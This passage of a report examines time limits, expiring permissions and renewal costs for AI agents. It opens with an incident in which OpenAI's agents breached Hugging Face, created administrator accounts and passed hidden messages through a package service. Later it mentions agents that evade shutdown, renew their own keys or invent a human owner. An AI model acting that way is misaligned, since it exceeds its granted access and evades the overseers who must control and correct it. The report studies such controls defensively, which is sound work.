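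Hugging Face had shut the agents out but could not switch them off, because they ran on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible for the breach. It received an alert about its own systems at 12:03 on 19 July and began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part in the breach through this exchange.

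OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff who looked into the alert on 27 June already knew that the agents were using the package service to pass messages. OpenAI now has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

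On 20 July OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July the staff had shut down all the work they knew of that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. These steps worked because the agents had no computers or model of their own. Equally skilled agents running an open-weight model on machines outside OpenAI's control could have lost every Hugging Face credential on 13 July and started looking for others that afternoon.

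## Giving agents an expiry date: who could do it and at what cost

Most of the expiry dates described so far apply to keys, certificates or models, which software can often replace automatically. Several proposals from 2024 to 2026 would instead give a time-to-live to the agent itself or to its permission to act. The company that runs an agent, its cloud provider and its model provider could each enforce such a limit. They would reach different agents, and each would sometimes stop useful ones.

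### A limit on unattended steps

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, made an early case for limiting how long agents run in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a Lawfare podcast interview. He worries about agents that people set running and forget. A subscription regularly gives its user a chance to stop, and the payments can be traced to that person. If someone pays in advance, say for ten years of computing, an agent may provide neither safeguard. Someone could give an agent $500 to harass a stranger online, and the agent could continue after that person had forgotten the grudge.

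Zittrain's remedy comes from the way the internet handles misdirected data. Every packet carries a number, and each router that forwards the packet reduces the number by one. The router that brings the number to zero discards the packet, so it can't circulate forever. An agent would get a similar allowance of steps, and when it had used them all, it would pause until a person restarted it. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others. Websites could see the allowance and be wary of an agent with a million steps.

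A router can enforce a packet's hop limit because it doesn't belong to the sender. No similar independent system counts an agent's steps. If the agent's own software keeps the count, its owner or a rogue agent could change it. Zittrain also wants agents to carry a label, like a car's licence plate, that is traceable to whoever is responsible, and suggests capping the legal liability of companies that use these labels. That might persuade large companies to take part, but somebody who wanted to harass a stranger would have little reason to use a label.

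Counting steps is also a poor way to catch slow agents. Zittrain describes two booksellers whose programs raised their prices for the same used book into the millions of dollars. One program apparently set its price 1% below the other's, and the other set its price 30% above the first's. If each did this once a day, both prices rose by about 29% a day, and a $20 book would reach $2.4 million in about 46 days. A limit of 30 days would have stopped the programs at about $39,000. A limit of 1,000 steps would have let them run for almost three years at one step a day. An agent that wakes every five minutes, as OpenLife's agents did at first, would reach that limit in less than four days if each waking counted as one step. A limit in days therefore suits orphaned agents better, while a limit in steps is more useful against an agent that does a lot of damage in an afternoon.

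### Permissions that end with their parent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends time limits for sub-agents, which a supervising agent starts to do parts of its task. If somebody shuts down the supervisor, the sub-agents can keep running. The framework's main remedy is for the supervisor to pass the shutdown signal on to every sub-agent it started. The time limit is a backstop in case the signal never arrives, perhaps because the supervisor crashed. Caps on the number of sub-agents, their requests and their use of computing power restrict what any that are still running can do in the meantime.

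Suppose a supervisor starts ten sub-agents at 9:00, each with a limit of 24 hours, and crashes at noon. All ten stop by 9:00 the next day. But if each sub-agent can start another with a fresh 24 hours, the group can run indefinitely. The limit works only if sub-agents get only the time their parent has left.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a design with this property. Every permission covers a particular operation on a particular resource and has a finite time-to-live. When a person delegates to an agent, and that agent delegates to another, the system records the whole chain. It handles each proposed action as follows:

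1. It removes expired permissions from every link in the chain.
2. It keeps only the permissions that every link still holds.
3. It refuses the action if none of the remaining permissions covers it.
4. It checks any conditions on the permission, and whether the agent's earlier actions in the session make this one unsafe.
5. It lets the action proceed or intervenes, for example by pausing the agent, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions or undoing earlier work.

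If Kᵢ(t) is the set of unexpired permissions that link i holds at time t, the last agent in the chain can use

K\*(t) = K₀(t) ∩ K₁(t) ∩ … ∩ Kₙ(t).

For example, on 1 March an employee gives an agent access to customer records for 30 days. On 29 March the agent gives a sub-agent the same access, also for 30 days. Tallam has a separate rule that a delegated permission can't have a longer time-to-live than its parent, but this delegation passes because both permissions last 30 days. The sub-agent still loses access on 31 March, when the agent's own permission expires, because a sub-agent can use only the permissions that every link in the delegation chain holds.

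Long-running work can continue because a controller renews the permission at intervals, and the system logs each renewal. However, the design doesn't require the controller to be a person. If a company writes a script that renews every permission overnight, an orphaned agent could run for years and leave a complete record of its renewals. Automatic certificate renewal has the same weakness. The design limits orphaned agents only if a person has to renew the permission at the start of the chain.

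Tallam built and tested the part that makes these decisions. It took less than ten microseconds per decision, so the checks themselves shouldn't slow agents down much. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents. The design controls only actions that pass through it, so an agent that finds another way to reach a database also escapes the time limit.

### Why cancelling a permission may not stop the work

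Suppose a purchasing agent reserves goods with a supplier and puts the order in a queue for another program to process. The company then cancels the agent's task, ends its process and revokes its key. These steps all succeed, but the order still goes through because the queue had already accepted it and the other program uses its own key. Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to explain why these steps don't prove that an agent's work has ended. The company could shut down the program that handles the queue, but this might also stop orders from a department that still needs that program.

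Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for withdrawing one permission and everything that depends on it:

1. A central record retires the permission, so nobody can delegate it again. It also fixes a list of the systems that the work could have reached and the messages still in transit.
2. Each system on the list sets up a fence at the last point where it can refuse an action. From then on, it rejects any action that relies on the retired permission.
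3. Each system accounts for the work it already holds. It may have ended the work, accepted it before the fence went up, or moved it to another permission that is still valid. Anything else counts as open or unknown.
4. Each system signs a statement of what it found. A separate verifier checks that the statements cover the whole list and that every message has exactly one recorded outcome.

The verifier then reports that the work under the permission has ended, that some of it is still live, or that the result is uncertain. If one system doesn't respond, the result stays uncertain however long the company waits. This is sensible, since that system may still be holding an order.

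The tests were small and used no real outside providers. An action already in the schedule still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the permission but set up no fence. Two runs with a fence blocked the action, as did two others that tested a restart and an out-of-date process. This is good evidence that the missing fence causes the problem, but it doesn't show how the procedure would work across dozens of companies.

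The list of systems is probably the hardest part. Many outside services don't let customers list pending work or refuse it at the last moment, and even one such service leaves the result uncertain. The procedure also can't undo an action that a system accepted before its fence was in place.

An expiry date can fail in the same way as revocation. If the purchasing agent's permission ends at midnight and the program that handles the queue never checks the date, an order scheduled for 9:00 the next morning will still go through. An expiry date is reliable only if the service checks the permission when it carries out the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for a check at each tool call and lists enforcement while the agent is running as one of the main unsolved problems.

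### Limits set by the company that runs the agent

The company that runs an agent is in the best position to shut it down, because the company issues most of the agent's permissions and can find out whether anyone still needs the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each agent have its own identity, with a named person who oversees it, instead of borrowing a user's account. If the sales agent from the earlier example had also had an end date on its permissions, it would have lost access to the customer database some time after its owner left, even though the key belonged to a service account.

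Few companies have a complete list of their agents, so a limit that depends on such a list would miss many of the neglected ones. A rule that limits the life of every new key also covers unlisted agents, as long as their keys are newer than the rule. If a Mistral customer has set a maximum of 90 days, a new key with no end date, or a later one, expires after 90 days. The server applies the rule whether a person or a program requests the key.

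The agent must not be able to renew its own permission. But agents that manage cloud systems often need the right to create accounts and keys. Such an agent could give itself another 90 days without any bad intent if it mistook the approaching expiry date for a fault to fix.

A company's limits do much less against a rogue agent. They would revoke the permissions the company gave it, but not the keys it had stolen elsewhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown are at the edge of what the deploying organisation can control. It recommends capping spending and the number of copies, and using models that aren't capable enough to replicate. A less capable model may also be worse at the agent's job.

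### Limits set by a cloud provider

A cloud provider could stop each rented machine after a fixed period unless the customer confirmed that it was still in use. This would stop orphaned agents on forgotten machines, whatever model or keys they used. In 2026 a rented machine generally runs for as long as somebody pays, and the provider usually can't tell whether it is running an agent, a website or a hospital's database. A limit on every machine would therefore disrupt a lot of ordinary software. The provider could instead limit only the machines that customers declared to be running agents, but it would then miss any agents that customers didn't declare.

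Stopping the machine doesn't always stop the agent, either. Companies often set up their systems to start a new machine when an old one fails, so an agent that keeps its instructions and notes in separate storage could be running again within minutes. To stop such an agent, the provider would have to apply the limit to the customer's whole project or account, and a missed confirmation would then do much more damage.

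Repeated identity checks would mainly affect rogue agents on accounts with false identities, which might fail the next check. In the earlier estimate of an agent's expected life, identity checks caused about half of all fatal breaks. An orphaned agent on a company's account would pass, because somebody in the finance department can prove that the company is real, and the check doesn't test whether anyone is looking after the agent.

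One person may also have many agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of nearly 90 agents each, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The framework suggests allowing each person only one basic identity, from which all their agents' identities would derive. This would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands of people, but according to the framework, checks based on official documents, phone numbers or payment cards are hard to scale.

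A cloud provider could deal with Zittrain's example of prepaid computing more easily, by accepting ten years' payment in advance but still requiring the customer to confirm each year that the machine should keep running. An agent that pays from its own cryptocurrency wallet, like those in Spore.fun, might choose a provider that doesn't ask for confirmation. Both kinds of limit work best if most providers adopt them.

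### Limits set by a model provider

A model provider could set a maximum age for API keys. With a 90-day limit, an orphaned agent that used a static key would lose access to its model within three months, wherever it ran. The limit would also cut off some undiscovered malware. It might have disabled SesameOp, which had room for only one key, though the attackers could have installed a new version with a fresh key.

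In 2026 model providers such as Anthropic mostly let customers decide whether to set an expiry date for their agents. A provider that imposed a strict limit on its own might lose customers to a competitor that didn't. GitHub faced less of this risk when it capped npm tokens at 90 days, because developers who publish JavaScript packages can't easily move to another registry.

Providers are also moving customers away from the keys that such a limit would affect. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* announces the general release of the system described earlier, which replaces static keys with short-lived tokens. A maximum key age would not stop an orphaned agent that uses this system, because Anthropic's software renews the tokens automatically.

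A provider that wanted to stop such an agent would need to put an end date on the machine's permission to fetch tokens, which would themselves still last only minutes. It could, for example, ask a company's administrator to confirm once a year that each service account should still have that permission.

None of this would stop an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine. It would also do little against an agent that can open accounts or create keys, since the agent could replace each key before it expired. Limiting key age would therefore mainly restrict orphaned agents and simple malware. Closing the whole account would be more useful against a capable rogue agent, but the model provider would need to know which account to close.

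### The cost of renewing 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each confirmation takes a person five minutes, and owners miss 1% of confirmations for agents the company still needs. The last column of the table assumes that owners leave at random times and that nobody confirms an orphaned agent by mistake.

| Confirmation | Staff hours a year | Useful agents stopped a year | Average time an orphan keeps running |
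|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 83 | 10 | 6 months |
| Quarterly | 333 | 40 | 46 days |
| Monthly | 1,000 | 120 | 15 days |
| Weekly | 4,333 | 520 | 3.5 days |
| Daily | 30,417 | 3,650 | 12 hours |

Monthly confirmation takes more than half of one employee's working year, while daily confirmation would take about 17 full-time employees. The figures for useful agents are numbers of stops, so an agent that the company restarts can be counted more than once.

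More frequent confirmation quickly becomes poor value for the work involved. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents lose their owners each year. Moving from quarterly to monthly confirmation prevents about 3,000 days of unattended running for an extra 667 hours of work, or about 13 minutes for each day prevented. Moving from monthly to daily prevents about 1,500 more days, but preventing each one takes 20 hours of work.

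The best interval depends on how much harm an orphaned agent does and how costly it is to stop a useful one. Let c be the staff time per confirmation, D the cost of stopping a useful agent, and h the harm an orphan does per day, all in hours of work. Let m be the chance that an owner misses a confirmation and r the chance that an agent loses its owner in a given year. An agent that needs confirmation every T days then costs

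(365/T)(c + mD) + rhT/2

hours a year, which is lowest when

T = √(730(c + mD)/(rh)).

If each confirmation takes five minutes, the chance of losing the owner is 10% and an orphaned agent does one hour of harm per day, the best interval is about 25 days, assuming that stopping a useful agent does no harm. If each such stop does 100 hours of harm and owners miss 1% of confirmations, the interval rises to 89 days. The best interval shrinks with the square root of the harm an orphaned agent could do, so an agent that could do 100 times as much harm needs confirmation only ten times as often. That harm is by far the hardest figure to estimate, because most orphaned agents probably do very little damage and a few could cause a serious breach.

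Monitoring systems would be among the worst affected by expiry dates. An agent that checks a company's backups might send a message only when one fails. If nobody renews the agent, its silence will suggest that the backups are working, and the company may not find out otherwise until it needs a backup that doesn't exist. Such an agent needs more time between renewals, or a second program that raises an alarm when the agent stops.

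For a small organisation with ten agents, monthly confirmations take only ten hours a year, but there may be just one person who knows what the agents do. If that person is ill or on holiday, all ten could stop in the same week. The assumption that owners miss 1% of confirmations at random is therefore too optimistic for small organisations, where the misses would happen together.

A gradual shutdown would make these mistakes less harmful. The company could warn both the owner and a deputy two weeks before the deadline. If neither responded in time, the agent would lose permission to send or change anything but could still read data and report problems. The narrowed permissions in Tallam's design could be used for this. Two weeks later the agent would pause, keeping its settings and notes so that somebody could restart it. If the deputy caught nine out of ten missed confirmations, monthly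 renewal would stop about 12 useful agents a year instead of 120.

Under monthly renewal, the two-week grace period would also roughly double the average time that an orphaned agent runs, from 15 days to 29, although the agent would have fewer permissions for about half of that time. Warnings also fail if they go to somebody who has left. A short planned outage, like the one a developer suggested after the Assistants API closed, would alert the people who rely on the agent even if nobody knew who they were.

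### Approving renewals without looking

People may approve every renewal without much thought. Zittrain points out that users grant an app whatever permissions it asks for because they want what it offers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. A company could then spend 1,000 hours a year on confirmations and still have most of its orphaned agents.

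Research on forced password changes gives some support to this objection. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 university accounts whose users had to change their passwords regularly. Given an old password, their program could work out the new one within seconds about 41% of the time, because many people had made only a small change. The 2025 guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, tell organisations not to require password changes on a schedule, but to require one when there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password.

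This evidence applies only partly to agents. Forced password changes work poorly because people choose predictable replacements, whereas a provider generates each new API key at random, so the old key gives no clue to the next. NIST's advice on passwords is therefore not an argument against expiring API keys. But the study does show that people often do the least that a forced renewal requires, and renewing an agent may require only one click.

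The effect of careless approval is easy to estimate. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves an orphaned agent with probability a each time its renewal comes up. With confirmations every T days, the orphan runs on average for

T/2 + T · a/(1 − a)

days after it loses its owner. With monthly confirmation and a 90% chance of wrongful approval, that is about 289 days. With quarterly confirmation and a 10% chance, it is about 56 days. The company could afford 15 minutes for each quarterly review in the same 1,000 hours that it would spend on five-minute monthly ones. Careful reviews four times a year would be much better than careless ones every month, if the extra ten minutes really did make people more careful.

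A better renewal form might help more than extra time. It could ask for the current owner's name, the agent's purpose and a recent piece of its work that somebody used. Software could check the owner against the staff directory and look for signs that anybody had opened the agent's reports. A person would then need to examine only doubtful or high-risk agents. If the automatic checks cleared 800 of the 1,000 agents each month, reviewers with 1,000 hours a year could spend 25 minutes a month on each of the other 200.

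Evidence of ownership doesn't always show that someone is overseeing the agent. When an employee leaves, the system may transfer all of her agents to her manager, who can pass every check without knowing they exist. The form should therefore require the new owner to accept each agent and explain what it does. An agent with access to its owner's email might also answer the form itself, much as the fictional agent in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* invented a human owner. The owner should have to confirm the answers with something the agent can't use, such as a physical security key.

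NIST's exception for compromised passwords suggests that the company could also ask for confirmation when something changes. It could require a fresh confirmation when an owner leaves, an agent gains new permissions, or nobody has used the agent's work for two months. These requests would be rarer than monthly ones and would come with a reason, so people might take them more seriously. A quarterly or yearly deadline would still be useful for changes that nobody recorded.

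Companies can also measure how carefully people review renewals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends putting known errors into a review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. For renewals, a company could add 20 fictitious agents with no owner or purpose. If staff approved ten of them, the chance of wrongful approval would be around 50%. Under monthly confirmation, a real orphan would then run for about 46 days on average, three times the figure in the table.
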